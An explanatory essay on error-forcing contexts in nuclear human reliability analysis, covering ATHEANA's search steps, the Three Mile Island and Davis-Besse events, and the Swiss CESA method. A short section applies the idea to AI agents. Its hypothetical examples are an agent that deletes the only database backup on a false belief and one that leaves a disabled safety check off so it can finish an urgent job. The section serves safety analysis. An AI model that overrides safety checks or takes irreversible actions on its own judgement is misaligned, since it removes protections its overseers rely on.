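# Error-Forcing Contexts: Finding Situations in Which Competent Operators or AI Agents Would Sensibly Act Wrongly

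## What an error-forcing context is

An error-forcing context is a situation that makes a harmful action look right to a competent person, and so makes that action much more likely. The term comes from the safety analysis of nuclear power plants. In the 1990s, researchers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, developed ATHEANA, a method based on the idea. The name first stood for "A Technique for Human Error Analysis" and later for "A Technique for Human Event Analysis". Analysts use the method to look for error-forcing contexts before they occur. These contexts usually combine several problems. For example, a valve has failed, a gauge gives a misleading reading, and the crew's training leads them to the wrong response in this case.

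ATHEANA is a method of human reliability analysis (HRA), the study of how people's actions contribute to accidents. HRA is mostly used in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models the sequences of events that lead to an accident and estimates the frequency of each. In an example from the NRC's *ATHEANA User's Guide* (2007), a plant loses its main feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor system, once in ten years. The auxiliary supply then fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The operators must then start emergency cooling by hand, and they fail to do so five times in a thousand. The frequency of the whole sequence is 0.1 per year × 10⁻⁴ × (5 × 10⁻³), or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year.

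The last factor is the human error probability, which HRA exists largely to supply. Reviewers distrusted such numbers from early on. *A Technique for Human Error Analysis (ATHEANA)* (Cooper, Ramey-Smith et al., 1996) recounts that a commission reviewing the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants criticized the thin data on human performance and the study's omission of the possibility that operators could make an accident worse. Six months after that review, operators at Three Mile Island made an accident worse.

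### From error rates to situations

The field calls the HRA methods of the 1970s and 1980s "first-generation". In the best known of them, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, the analyst divides a job into steps such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, assigns an error rate to each, and adjusts the rates for conditions such as stress. Cooper and colleagues thought this reduced the operator to a "procedure reader-switch turner". Other methods of the period concentrated on whether the crew had enough time. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in its letter *NUREG-1624, Revision 1, Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines* (1999), judged that the early models had made no serious attempt to use cognitive science, and that their focus on "human error" carried a connotation of blame. (The committee advises the NRC.)

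By about 1990, several researchers wanted a second generation of methods. One of them, the risk analyst Ed Dougherty, published a call for it that year and later became one of ATHEANA's sharper critics. Analysts using a second-generation method ask how the situation looked to the operator and what about it would have made the wrong action attractive. The NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) places ATHEANA in this group.

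The argument for the change came mainly from accident records. Risk models of the time typically represented human failure as a skipped procedure step. Cooper and colleagues found that operators in real events often worsened the plant's condition by doing things that nothing required of them. They cite an NRC count of 14 events in 41 months in which crews had inappropriately bypassed or defeated automatic safety systems. The crews did not look irrational once the analysts had reconstructed the circumstances. In the serious cases, the plant behaved outside its expected range, the crew did not understand the behaviour or recognize the evidence of the plant's true state, and the prepared plans did not help.

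The same task can be easy or nearly impossible depending on plant conditions, which a single error rate for the task tends to miss. Cooper and colleagues give the example of controls spread over several panels. If an accident unfolds in the usual way, the operator has time to walk from one panel to the next. In a faster version of the same accident, the actions fall due almost together, and the panels are too far apart for an operator who would otherwise have managed to complete them in time.

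### Three Mile Island

In a pressurized-water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply called feedwater. A tank called the pressurizer holds a cushion of steam above water, which lets operators control the system's pressure. In 1979, operators also relied on the water level in that tank to judge how full the system was.

In the early hours of 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania had been trying for about 11 hours to clear a blocked line in the water-purification equipment. They used compressed air from the supply that works the plant's control valves. Moisture got into that supply, valves closed, and the feedwater stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Backup feedwater could not reach the steam generators because its valves were shut, probably since maintenance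 work 42 hours earlier, and tags on the control panel hid the indicators that showed this. Pressure rose, and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened to release it. The valve then stuck open, so the reactor kept losing coolant.

The NRC's *Representations of Selected Operational Events from an ATHEANA Perspective* (2000) describes the information the crew had. The relief valve indicator showed the valve as closed because it registered the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The pipe downstream was hot, which would ordinarily point to a leak, but the crew knew this valve had been leaking for some time. The pressurizer level was high and rising.

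The crew took that to mean there was too much water. If the tank fills completely and the steam cushion disappears, which operators call "going solid", they can lose control of the pressure and may break the system open. These operators came from the Navy's nuclear programme, where going solid was a major concern, and the plant's own training had not changed that. The written procedures also set a limit of 400 inches on the pressurizer level. About five minutes into the event, the level was 363 inches and rising. High-pressure injection, the emergency system that pumps water into the reactor, had started automatically, and the crew cut it back almost to nothing.

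Grant them the belief, and the action is hard to fault: nobody should pump more water into a system that is about to overfill.

The system was emptying. An ordinary small leak makes the water level in the pressurizer fall, but a leak at the top of the pressurizer makes it rise. As the pressure dropped, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer while the total amount in the system fell. The crew had no training in leaks at the top of the pressurizer, and the procedures for loss of coolant gave no direct guidance on them.

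For hours, the crew interpreted contrary evidence to fit what they already believed. Between 04:14 and 04:20, a safety disk burst on the tank that collects the relief valve's discharge. At 04:38 the operators learned that the drainage pumps in the reactor building were running, and turned them off. Twice they attributed the discharge pipe's high temperature to heat left over from the valve's first opening. They assumed that very high temperature readings from the core came from faulty instruments. They did not isolate the leak until about 06:22 and, according to the NRC's log, did not start an injection pump by hand until 07:20. Fuel temperatures exceeded 2,500°F.

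A reconstruction like this deserves some suspicion, because John Wreathall, who prepared it, also helped to write ATHEANA, and because anyone can find reasons for an action once the outcome is known. But Mike Derivan, who had no stake in the method, reached a similar view. He was shift supervisor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when an event there began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident would, with feedwater lost and a relief valve stuck open. His *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* defends the Pennsylvania crew on those grounds. As an operator defending other operators, he is hardly neutral, but he had faced nearly the same situation eighteen months before they did.

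The industry then overhauled its procedures, training and control rooms, but the pattern recurred. At Crystal River in Florida in December 1991, a pressurizer spray valve, which lets in water to lower the pressure, stuck partly open while its indicator showed it closed. The briefing at the start of the crew's shift had mentioned trouble with that indicator. When pressure fell, the crew attributed this to the reactor cooling down and bypassed the automatic safety systems for six minutes.

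### Davis-Besse

The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) describes the plant's second and more famous event, the loss of all its feedwater on 9 June 1985. At 1:35 a.m., one of the two main pumps shut down while the reactor was at 90% power. The reactor shut down thirty seconds later. Steam valves then closed unnecessarily and cut off steam to the other main pump. An operator's mistake, two faulty valves and the shutdown of both auxiliary pumps cut off the remaining feedwater. The steam generators essentially boiled dry. Without them to remove heat, the pressure in the reactor system rose.

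Operators have a last resort for this condition, called feed and bleed. They cool the core by running the injection pumps and holding a relief valve open, so that cold water enters and hot water leaves. This means deliberately opening the kind of leak that caused the damage at Three Mile Island, and spilling reactor coolant that must then be cleaned up. The Davis-Besse crew held off on feed and bleed. Operators instead left the control room, opened the faulty valves by hand, reset the auxiliary pumps and brought a spare electric pump into service. They restored feedwater and shut the plant down without major damage or any abnormal release of radioactivity.

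*Human errors of commission revisited* (Dougherty, 1997) classes the crew's failure to attempt feed and bleed as deliberate and, in hindsight, successful. The crew's conduct is consistent with expecting feedwater to return before they needed such a drastic measure. In its 2007 guide, the NRC tells analysts to look for this same hazard, in which the auxiliary feedwater faults turn out to be minor, the operators expect to fix them at any moment, and they delay feed and bleed past the point when they should have started it.

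Both crews had what can be called a "coherent reason", a goal and a belief that together make an action look right to the person taking it. At Three Mile Island the goal was sound but the belief was false. If someone had convinced the crew that the valve was open, they would presumably have turned the injection back up. The Davis-Besse operators knew that they had no feedwater. They had to choose between protecting the core immediately, which was certain to bring losses, and avoiding those losses at some risk to the core. The distinction between the cases isn't perfectly clear, since the choice at Davis-Besse also depended on a belief about how soon the pumps would run. But a better valve indicator would have helped a great deal at Three Mile Island, and it is hard to think of an instrument that would have settled the choice at Davis-Besse.

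### The terms and the four stages

ATHEANA's vocabulary separates what people did from what it did to the plant, and both from the circumstances.

| Term | Meaning | At Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | An action wrongly taken, or wrongly not taken, that leaves the system less safe | Cutting back injection; leaving the backup feedwater valves shut |
| Error of commission | An unsafe action that consists in doing something harmful, as opposed to failing to do something needed | Cutting back injection |
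| Human failure event | The loss of a safety function in a risk model that results from one or more unsafe actions | Loss of high-pressure injection |
| Performance-shaping factor | An influence on how well people perform, such as training, procedures, workload or displays | Navy training; useful indicators on back panels |
| Nominal scenario | The way an event is normally expected to unfold | A small leak that lowers the pressurizer level |
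| Deviation scenario | A plausible departure from the nominal scenario that may mislead those responding to it | A leak at the top of the pressurizer, with the level rising |
| Error-forcing context | A combination of system conditions and performance-shaping factors that makes an unsafe action much more likely | That leak, together with the misleading indicator, the training and the procedures |

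An unsafe action need not be anyone's fault. Cooper and colleagues stress that circumstances often set people up to take one.

The method traces an unsafe action to its source using a model from cognitive psychology that divides an operator's response into four stages. In detection, the operator notices that something abnormal is happening. In situation assessment, the operator forms an explanation of what has happened and uses it to infer what else must be true and what will happen next. In response planning, the operator chooses goals and a course of action, often one set out in a procedure. In response implementation, the operator carries out that course of action.

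The stages matter because the same outward failure can start in any of several stages. An operator who fails to open a valve may have skipped a line in the procedure or misread the valve's label (failures of implementation). He may have misunderstood the state of the plant and picked up the wrong procedure (a failure of assessment), or taken the steps out of order because he thought that order was better (a failure of planning). Each case appears in a risk model as "operator fails to open valve", though the remedies are very different.

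In the NRC's reconstruction, the operators' decision to cut injection at Three Mile Island was an error in situation assessment. Davis-Besse fits better under response planning. Cooper and colleagues associate these two stages with mistakes, in which people do what they intended but the intention was wrong. Detection and implementation mostly produce slips and lapses, in which people's actions differ from what they intended. Coherent reasons for acting wrongly are therefore found mainly in situation assessment and response planning.

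In an error-forcing context, operators usually go wrong by relying on a habit that works well on other days. They match a pattern of readings to a cause they know, because working out every event from first principles would take longer than they have. When an unusual event resembles a familiar one, this habit can lead them to the wrong cause. Observers can see only the action that results, not the habit behind it. Cooper and colleagues concede that their four-stage account is simplified and one of several they could have used.

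### The dispute over "forcing"

Critics criticized the term "error-forcing context" almost at once. Dougherty passes on an objection from his colleague Martin Stutzke that if a situation forces an action, the person had no chance of success, so it makes no sense to call the action an error. Taken literally, the term is therefore a contradiction. Older terms such as "error-likely situation" had avoided this problem.

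The 1996 report by Cooper and colleagues defines an error-forcing context in two ways. It first describes a confluence of conditions that will "virtually guarantee human error", and some pages later a situation in which human error is only "likely". Three years later, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found a wider gap in the draft it reviewed. The draft's definition also called error "likely", but a later chapter allowed for an error-forcing context "so noncompelling that there is no increased likelihood" of the unsafe action. The committee called the term misleading in some situations and asked for another. The NRC kept the term but weakened the definition, and its 2007 guide describes an error-forcing context as one in which unsafe actions are "more likely to occur".

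The contradiction goes away if "forcing" refers to a high conditional probability. Let P(U | C) be the probability of an unsafe action U in context C, and P(U | N) its probability in the nominal scenario. Then C is error-forcing for U when P(U | C) is much larger than P(U | N), even if it is well below 1. An example in the 2007 guide uses invented numbers that fit this definition. Operators fail to start feed and bleed with probability 0.01 in the nominal context and 0.1 in a harder one with many extra faults and alarms. They shut it off too early with probability 0.0001 in the nominal context and 0.01 in the harder one. Most crews succeed even in the harder context, so success was possible and Stutzke's condition for an error holds. But the harder context makes the first failure ten times as likely and the second a hundred times as likely. On this reading, a "noncompelling" context is a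 candidate that the analyst examined and should have rejected.

The reading is somewhat vague about how large an increase counts as "much larger", but "much more likely" at least excludes a rise in probability from 0.010 to 0.011. The 2007 wording has no threshold, so that rise would satisfy it.

It also helps with a difficult case from Dougherty. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska in July 1992, a safety valve leaked and the pressure gauge on the front panel read too high. The accurate gauges were on a back panel, out of the crew's sight. The crew reduced injection, apparently as the procedure directed for the pressure they could see. Dougherty holds that the panel operator's misjudgement "could not reasonably be called an error", since nothing on his panel gave him reason to doubt the gauge. For that operator the probability was perhaps close to 1, and Stutzke's point is a strong one. But a technical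 adviser found the mismatch and reported it to the senior operator, who sided with the panel operator, the man he usually worked with. The senior operator could have got it right. The same event was close to forcing for one person and much less so for another, so the probability has to be stated for a particular person at a particular time. The term "unsafe action" fits what both men did, because it describes what happened to the plant without implying blame.

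### The same question about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as run programs, edit files or send messages. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. It is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses steps based on their likely outcomes, so that a different goal, or different information about the situation, would lead it to take different steps.

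AI agents can act wrongly for both kinds of coherent reason. An agent that has to free storage space might delete the only backup of a database because an outdated record lists the file as a duplicate. Like the crew at Three Mile Island, it has a reasonable goal and a false belief. Another agent might find a safety check switched off and leave it off, having worked out that it can finish an urgent job within a minute and restore the check afterwards. Like the crew at Davis-Besse, it has the facts right and is trading one goal against another. Neither agent needs to be incompetent or malicious, and an ordinary test of the same task, with an accurate record and the check switched on, would reveal no fault in either. The question is whether a procedure developed for control-room crews can find such situations for an AI agent before it meets them in use.

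## Searching for error-forcing contexts in a nuclear plant

*Philosophy of ATHEANA*, by Bley, Cooper and colleagues, bases the method's search on the premise that operators act logically on their understanding of the plant, even when that understanding is wrong. If so, someone who knows the plant and its crews well should be able to predict where operators will go wrong. Simulator instructors could already do this informally. They had found they could make operators fail by choosing the right combination of plant conditions and mindset. ATHEANA is an attempt to turn that skill into a procedure others can follow.

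*A Description of the Revised ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis)*, by Forester, Bley and colleagues, lists the faults that a plant trial in 1997 and a peer review in 1998 exposed in the first version. One was that the instructions for finding troublesome scenarios had too many places where "and then a miracle has to occur". The NRC rebuilt the search for its 2000 report and simplified it in the 2007 guide. The first seven of the guide's nine steps make up the search. In the last two, analysts estimate probabilities, mainly by questioning experts, and enter them in the risk model. Analysts often move back and forth between the steps.

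### The team and the action

An HRA analyst leads the team. The NRC recommends adding an analyst who knows the plant's risk model, a simulator trainer, a senior reactor operator, a specialist who can calculate how temperatures, pressures and flows change during an accident, and, where possible, the staff responsible for the emergency procedures. The two analysts can do much of the analysis themselves and call in the others at critical points.

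An analysis that saves time by reasoning only from written procedures can miss how crews behave. The NRC saw this when it used ATHEANA to study pressurized thermal shock, the danger that sudden cooling will crack a reactor vessel that is still under pressure. In some simulator exercises, crews responded in ways that surprised their own trainers. At one plant, a crew worked slowly and methodically through its procedures during a fast overcooling event. The conditions for thermal shock were already present before the crew reached the relevant steps, and at least some of its members had noticed those conditions fairly early. An analyst with only the documents would probably have assumed that the crew reached those steps in time. Simulators can't reproduce every real event, so the NRC treats the exercises as strong evidence about a crew but not as a forecast.

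The team also has to put its question in a form that it can answer with the analysis. In the guide's example, a manager asks how safety would change if operators trained on a certain emergency procedure every three years instead of every year. The analysts restate this as a question about how much less reliably crews would carry out that procedure. They can then narrow the scope. For instance, they can consider only small leaks if these are so much more frequent than large ones that they account for nearly all of the risk.

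Only some human actions deserve a full search. If an existing analysis already puts the probability of failure above about 0.3, finding a worse context will hardly change the result. The NRC directs analysts towards actions whose failure would most increase the plant's risk, and towards those whose uncertainty most affects the decision. Bley and colleagues warn that an emphasis on comprehensiveness "can be fatal" to a project with limited effort available. Analysts who choose poorly find out at the end, when weeks of work on an action have left the risk estimate unchanged.

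Analysts usually rank the actions already in the risk model, so they can overlook an action that the model leaves out. Older models left out most errors of commission. Ranking is a reasonable way to choose among known actions, but it can't be the only source of candidates.

### The nominal scenario

The team has to write down the expected course of an event before looking for departures from it. The description covers the state of the plant beforehand, the initiating event, the later failures and successes and when they occur, and the readings operators would see as the event develops.

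The timing of an accident alone shows when operators have time to take an unsafe action. After a loss of main feedwater, operators spend the first two minutes checking that the auxiliary supply and other equipment have started, and then up to an hour steadying the plant. During that hour they may cut back or shut down some of the auxiliary pumps to avoid overcooling. After a very large pipe break, the system loses almost all its pressure within 20 seconds. The first events are over before anyone in the control room recognizes them, so operators have little chance to do anything harmful in those seconds.

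The NRC's 2000 report also requires the description of the nominal scenario to match what operators expect. If all the operators understand an event in the same way, the plant has a "consensus operator model", and the nominal scenario should follow it. Analysts learn whether operators share a model by talking to them and their trainers. If crews have different expectations, different departures from the nominal scenario may mislead different crews.

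Risk analysts often assume for convenience that all failures happen at time zero. An analyst who carries that assumption into the nominal scenario may later treat a pump that runs for 20 minutes and then stops as a deviation, although operators would consider it quite ordinary. The opposite mistake is to add extra faults, such as a broken gauge, to the nominal scenario, which leaves the team with no easy case to compare with the hard ones.

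The 2000 report justifies its focus on deviations by claiming that no serious accident has ever followed an expected scenario. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there have been few serious accidents and anyone who examines one closely will find some deviation. Most events that end harmlessly probably include deviations too. The claim is a good reason to look at deviations, but the rest of the search has to identify which ones are dangerous.

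### The unsafe action

Analysts commonly list possible human failures by going through the emergency procedures and asking whether the operators will carry out each step. Every item on such a list begins with "operator fails to". The NRC thinks a list made this way will very likely miss important events, because it contains only omissions.

ATHEANA's analysts start from the plant's safety functions instead. Bley and colleagues describe the first step as identifying the functional failures that rational human behaviour could cause. For each function, the team goes through the ways equipment can fail and asks what a person could do to produce the same result. If a pump doesn't start automatically, an operator may have failed to start it by hand as a backup (an omission) or may have blocked the automatic signal earlier (an error of commission). If a pump stops too soon, an operator may have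 switched it off. The team asks the same questions about valves that someone closes, opens or leaves in the wrong position.

The analyst then decides how finely to divide each failure. An operator can stop a pump by turning its switch to "off", but a new automatic signal may start it again. If the operator instead pulls the switch into a locked position, the pump stays off until someone releases it. Both actions stop the pump, but the automatic system can correct the mistake only in the first case.

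The NRC advises dividing a failure when its parts have different causes, likelihoods or effects on later actions, but concedes that analysts haven't used the method enough to show that this is usually necessary. When a team is looking for coherent reasons for an action, though, dividing the failure is nearly always necessary. "Loss of injection" describes only the state of the plant, whereas "operator stops injection because the system appears full" describes something a person might do and defend afterwards. If the team can't add a "because" that gives the operator's reason, it has probably described the failure too broadly.

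### Collecting vulnerabilities

The team next identifies whatever might lead this crew to make mistakes, without yet deciding what conditions would trigger them. The NRC suggests keeping the results on a "mental or literal blackboard" for the deviation search.

The 2007 guide has a checklist of 16 performance-shaping factors for this. The first four are training and experience, procedures, operators' tendencies and informal rules, and the availability and clarity of instruments. Six more cover the task (time available, complexity, and workload and stress) and the crew (its characteristics, staffing and communications). Five physical factors (the layout of controls, the environment, access to equipment, special tools and fitness) matter mostly outside the control room, where an operator may have to climb over pipes to reach a valve. The last factor is the possibility of distractions and departures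 from the expected sequence, which the next step covers.

Operators' tendencies are the most useful starting point for finding mistakes that look sensible. The NRC tabulates what operators of pressurized-water reactors usually do when a reading goes out of range. Some entries from its table follow.

| What operators notice | What they tend to do |
|---|---|
| Pressurizer level low or falling | Inject more water, or let less out |
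| Pressurizer level high or rising | Reduce or stop injection, or let more out |
| Pressurizer pressure low or falling | Inject more water, isolate possible leaks, stop the sprays and turn on the heaters |
| Core cooling too fast | Reduce or stop injection, close open relief valves |
| Steam generator level low or falling | Feed in more water, or use feed and bleed |
| Equipment vibrating or overheating | Shut it down or isolate it |

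Each response is usually right. The analyst has to find an event in which the reading has moved for some other reason. At Three Mile Island, the pressure was falling while the level rose, so the response in the third row was to increase injection and the response in the second was to reduce it. An analyst could in principle have found that conflict in advance by asking what kind of leak moves the two readings in opposite directions. The conflict is easier to see in hindsight, and the NRC compiled the table with that accident in mind.

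Informal rules are harder to find because many of them aren't in any procedure. Some come from training, such as not letting the pressurizer "go solid". Others are good practice, such as stopping a pump that has lost its lubricating-oil pressure. The NRC classes a third group as folklore, including the sayings that "a good operator always beats autoactuation" and that several failures in one system are impossible. Analysts learn such rules from interviews and from watching simulator sessions. Even a sound rule can do harm in the wrong event. If a failed gauge falsely shows that the last pump supplying the core has lost oil pressure, an operator who follows good practice will stop the pump and cut off water to the core.

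Two entries in the same table concern conflicts between goals, and both fit the delay at Davis-Besse. Operators may justify an unsafe action because the alternatives have bad consequences, or because success seems imminent.

Memory also biases what a crew thinks of first. People recall events that are recent, frequent or superficially similar to the current one. Most recency effects fade, so the analyst must decide which biases have become ingrained enough to count. The NRC suggests that Three Mile Island may have stayed "recent" for operators for many years. A simulator scenario that runs the same way every time can also create a lasting expectation.

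The NRC recommends drawing a flowchart of the procedures that separates the steps where operators make a decision from those where they only act or check. At each decision point, the analyst notes what could be ambiguous and what would happen if operators took the wrong branch. In the 2000 report, the NRC calls this mapping the only particularly time-consuming part of this stage of the analysis.

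A useful checklist entry is specific enough to suggest how a crew could be led into error, for example that the procedure gives them little direction to return to a step once they have passed it. "High stress" and "limited training" describe almost any emergency, so a list of such entries doesn't guide the next step of the analysis. The analyst also has to keep factors that do no harm in the nominal scenario, because a slow crew may have ample time in the expected version of an event and too little in a faster one.

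### The deviation search

Forester and colleagues organize the revised search around a "mismatch", usually between how the plant behaves and how the crew expects it to behave. The plant may respond differently, or at a different speed, than training has led operators to expect. The event may have an unusual cause, such as a partial failure that produces confusing symptoms, or the instruments may fail.

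To generate candidates, analysts use guide words borrowed from hazard and operability studies in the chemical industry. They apply each word to the initiating event and to what follows, and ask what would change. The examples below are from the NRC.

| Guide word | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|
| No, not | Safety injection does not start automatically at a low level, as it should |
| More, greater, larger | The break is somewhat larger than in the nominal scenario |
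| Less, smaller | The one working injection line delivers less water than expected |
| Early, late, never | Injection fails later on, because of a fault in room cooling, instead of failing to start |
| Quicker, slower | The reactor vessel loses pressure much more slowly |
| Shorter, longer | The batteries run down sooner |
| Part of, partial | A valve sticks partly open instead of fully open |
| In addition, as well as | Unrelated equipment faults set off further alarms |
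| Reversed | A stuck-open valve suddenly closes by itself |
| Repeated | A relief valve opens a second time |

The words overlap, which the NRC accepts because an analyst who misses a deviation under one word may find it under another. The words alone generate far more possibilities than anyone could examine, so analysts use the vulnerabilities on the blackboard to narrow them down.

One blackboard entry concerns a procedure that gives little direction to return to an earlier step. The nominal scenario is a loss of all feedwater, in which the crew should begin feed and bleed. The analyst looks for a variation that would take the crew past the feed-and-bleed step before they need it. The guide word "partial" leads to one: auxiliary feedwater starts but works poorly. When the crew reach the step, some water is still flowing, so they correctly move on. The supply then fails completely, and they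 have to realize that the step they passed now applies. Without the blackboard entry, the analyst might have seen a weak auxiliary pump as a milder version of the accident.

The 2000 report sets out four overlapping searches. In the first, analysts work from guide words. In the second, they go through the decision points in the procedures and ask which departures would send a crew down the wrong branch. In the third, they trace what each system depends on, such as electric power or compressed air, to find other faults that could start the event or complicate it. In the fourth, they look for the operator tendencies and types of error that match the unsafe action. The 2007 guide reduces the scheme to two kinds of difference, in the plant and in the crew. Crew differences matter because nobody knows which crew will be on shift. Crews differ in how closely they follow procedures, how they communicate,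 and how often they stop to check that everyone understands the situation the same way.

To judge which candidates would really mislead people, analysts compare them with features of difficult scenarios that the researchers David Woods, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and their colleagues catalogued. Three of these features act on what the crew believe:

- In a garden path, the event begins with strong but wrong evidence of a simple problem. The correct symptoms appear later, and the operators may not notice them until it is too late.
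- In masking, the activity of other people or of automatic systems hides the key evidence or explains it away.
- Information may also be missing, because a sensor has failed, because the plant never had one, or because nobody is in a position to report.

Others affect the crew's choice of action. In a double bind, every option has a serious drawback. In a trade-off, operators must judge on the spot, for instance, whether to wait and see if a problem develops or to step in before they know its cause. Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse differ in the same way.

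The NRC also gives questions about individual readings. A change may be too small to set off an alarm, or so large that the needle sits unnoticed at the end of its scale. Two readings may change later than they should, and a crew that has already reached a diagnosis can dismiss the late evidence as "instrument error". For nearly every type of change, the analyst is also asked whether the situation now resembles a more familiar scenario. If so, the analyst should ask what the operators would do in that scenario, because they will probably do the same here.

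Bley and colleagues warn that analysts who don't understand the psychology behind past errors will find only repeats of past incidents. Such a team would list every misleading relief-valve indicator in the plant but miss a misleading level gauge. Other teams add coincidences until failure is certain, which makes the context too improbable to matter.

### Screening the candidates

Analysts must estimate the probability of an unsafe action separately for each context they keep and once more for the nominal scenario, so 16 contexts for a single action require 17 estimates. To limit this work, the NRC gives four questions for deciding which contexts to keep.

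First, the analysts judge how strongly the combined factors push towards the unsafe action. They also ask whether the crew would probably recover before serious harm, and whether the context is likely enough to matter. Finally, they look for contexts similar enough to combine.

Each complication added to a context makes error more likely but the context itself rarer. A fairly uncommon context can still account for most of the risk. In one of the guide's invented examples, a slow crew and a run of extraneous alarms coincide one time in eight, yet that context carries about seven times the risk calculated from the nominal scenario alone. By contrast, a context that requires a missing indicator, the slowest crew and another specific equipment failure all at once may add almost nothing to the total risk, even if nearly every crew would fail in it.

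Analyzing recovery takes the most care. Analysts identify what would correct the error, how much time remains, what would alert the crew and how compelling that alert would be, and whether extra people or tools would be available. If recovery is very likely, they can usually drop the context, although the NRC makes an exception for a context about as common as the nominal scenario.

Analysts can easily overestimate the chance that a crew will notice its own error. Suppose an analyst gives a crew a 10% chance of making an error and a 10% chance of failing to notice it, then multiplies the two to get 1%. This assumes that the two failures are independent. But a crew who stopped injection because they believed the system was full will read the next gauge with the same belief, and may well explain it away. In its 2000 report, the NRC calls the assumption of independence "a losing gamble" that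 is bound to hide important risks. A reviewer can spot this mistake by checking whether the analyst has explained why the new evidence would change the crew's mind, or has only noted that a new alarm would sound.

Screening depends heavily on the team's judgement, and a context dropped too early does not appear in the final numbers, so the NRC asks analysts to record which contexts they reject and why.

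### The valve on the icy roof

The 2007 guide illustrates the documentation with one example. A plant loses its condenser, which normally turns used steam back into water, and the reactor and turbine shut down. A valve that releases steam from one of the steam generators into the open air then sticks open. The escaping steam carries heat away, so the reactor system may cool dangerously fast. The operators stop the feedwater to that steam generator, but they also have to send someone to close a manual isolation valve within 30 minutes. That valve is on the roof of the turbine building, exposed to the weather, and the operator turns it with a long rod through a concrete barrier that protects him from the steam.

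The human failure event is failure to close the valve in time. In the nominal scenario, the weather is good and the control room contacts the local operator early.

The analyst uses the guide word "as well as" to add snow or ice on the roof, which is present about 25% of the year. The operator may slip or have to take precautions that slow him down. The analyst then considers differences between crews. In simulator training, most crews anticipated the need for someone on the roof and made the call while still in the first emergency procedure. About 20% tended to wait until they reached the relevant step in the procedure for excessive cooling. Waiting could use up 10 to 15 of the 30 minutes.

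Neither deviation has a relevant recovery action. Both reduce the same time margin, so the analyst combines them into one context. If the two conditions are independent, the combined context covers 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, of cases. Independence seems reasonable here because the valve's behavior on a given day doesn't depend on which crew is on shift, but the assumption would fail if, for example, the slower crews worked more of the winter shifts.

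An example with invented times shows why the combination matters. Suppose an early call comes after 3 minutes and a late one after 15, and the trip and the work together take 14 minutes in dry weather and 22 on ice.

| Conditions | Share of cases | Valve closed after |
|---|---|---|
| Dry roof, early call | 60% | 17 minutes |
| Icy roof, early call | 20% | 25 minutes |
| Dry roof, late call | 15% | 29 minutes |
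| Icy roof, late call | 5% | 37 minutes |

Only the last case misses the limit, so the combined context is the right one to keep. But if the job took 28 minutes on ice, an early call would also fail, after 31 minutes. The context to study would then be ice alone, at 25% of cases, and an analyst who had kept only the combination would have missed four-fifths of those cases. The analyst can find out how long the job takes on ice by timing someone making the trip, preferably in winter.

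The example demonstrates the method's bookkeeping well, but it is a rather poor illustration of an error-forcing context as meant here, because nobody takes a wrong action that looks sensible. Everyone involved understands what has happened and is trying to do the right thing. The methodical crew follow the procedure as written, and the operator on the roof turns the correct valve in the correct direction, but they fail because they finish too late. At Three Mile Island, the crew had time, but the context misled them about the plant's condition, and they did something harmful that looked correct.

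The same valve could create an error-forcing context if its indicator wrongly showed it closed and the crew had been feeding the steam generators a lot of cold water. Seeing the reactor cool, they might blame the feedwater, reduce it, and wait for the temperature to level off. They would send nobody to the roof to close the valve because they would believe it was already closed. Their goal would be sound, and they could defend the decision at an inquiry. The analyst would then have to ask whether the falling steam pressure in that one generator would be enough to change their minds.

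An analyst who follows the guide could find either version. The question about strength doesn't distinguish them, because it concerns how badly the factors affect performance, not whether the wrong action would look right to the crew. The question about recovery is more helpful, because operators who hold a false belief tend to keep it despite new evidence, a problem that an icy roof doesn't create. But a team that wants only sensible-looking wrong actions has to add its own test by asking, for each context, what the operators would say they were doing and why.

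## Starting the search from actions or from the crew's reasoning

An analyst using ATHEANA starts from a scenario and looks for actions that could do harm in it. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland instead start from the actions that emergency procedures call for and ask when each would be a mistake. Researchers at Électricité de France (EDF), which runs the French nuclear plants, start from the way a crew works together and ask when that way of working would fail.

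### CESA: the right action in the wrong event

Operators could harm a plant in an almost unlimited number of ways, since nearly any switch does damage in some situation or other. Analysts using the Swiss method, Commission Errors Search and Assessment (CESA), narrow this down by assuming that operators mostly do things they would rightly do in some other emergency. He, Andersson and colleagues (2018), in *Errors of Commission in HRA*, a review for Nordic plant operators and the Swedish regulator, give the method four steps:

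1. Catalogue the actions that the procedures require in response to plant events.
2. Pick out the actions that could disable systems important to the plant's risk.
3. For each of these, find specific scenarios in which the action would do harm but could wrongly appear to be required.
4. Describe each scenario in detail and estimate the probability of the error.

Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004), in *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*, tried this at a Swiss plant. One of the errors they examined was starting a reactor coolant pump, which circulates water through the reactor system. The search would have run roughly as follows. Some procedures call for starting the pump, so the analyst adds the action to the catalogue. The pump's shaft seals hold back reactor coolant and need cooling, so starting the pump at the wrong time could open a leak, which makes the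 action important enough to keep. The analyst then looks for an event in which the pump seems to be needed but its seals are short of cooling, and finds one in a partial failure of the plant's cooling-water system. Last, the analyst asks why a crew would go ahead. At this plant the procedure could mislead them, and they would also want to prevent a steam bubble from forming in the reactor system, so an operator who started the pump could defend the decision on both grounds.

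The team made preliminary estimates for four errors. *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (Reer, 2008) later listed these errors with their probabilities.

| Wrong action | Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a reactor coolant pump | Cooling water partly lost on the reactor side | 0.012 |
| Shutting off the cooling water to those pumps | Loss of AC power | 0.0011 |
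| Throttling feedwater, or stopping the reserve feedwater pumps and blocking their restart | Cooling water partly lost on the steam side | 0.00062 |
| Ending safety injection | Loss of coolant | 0.000064 |

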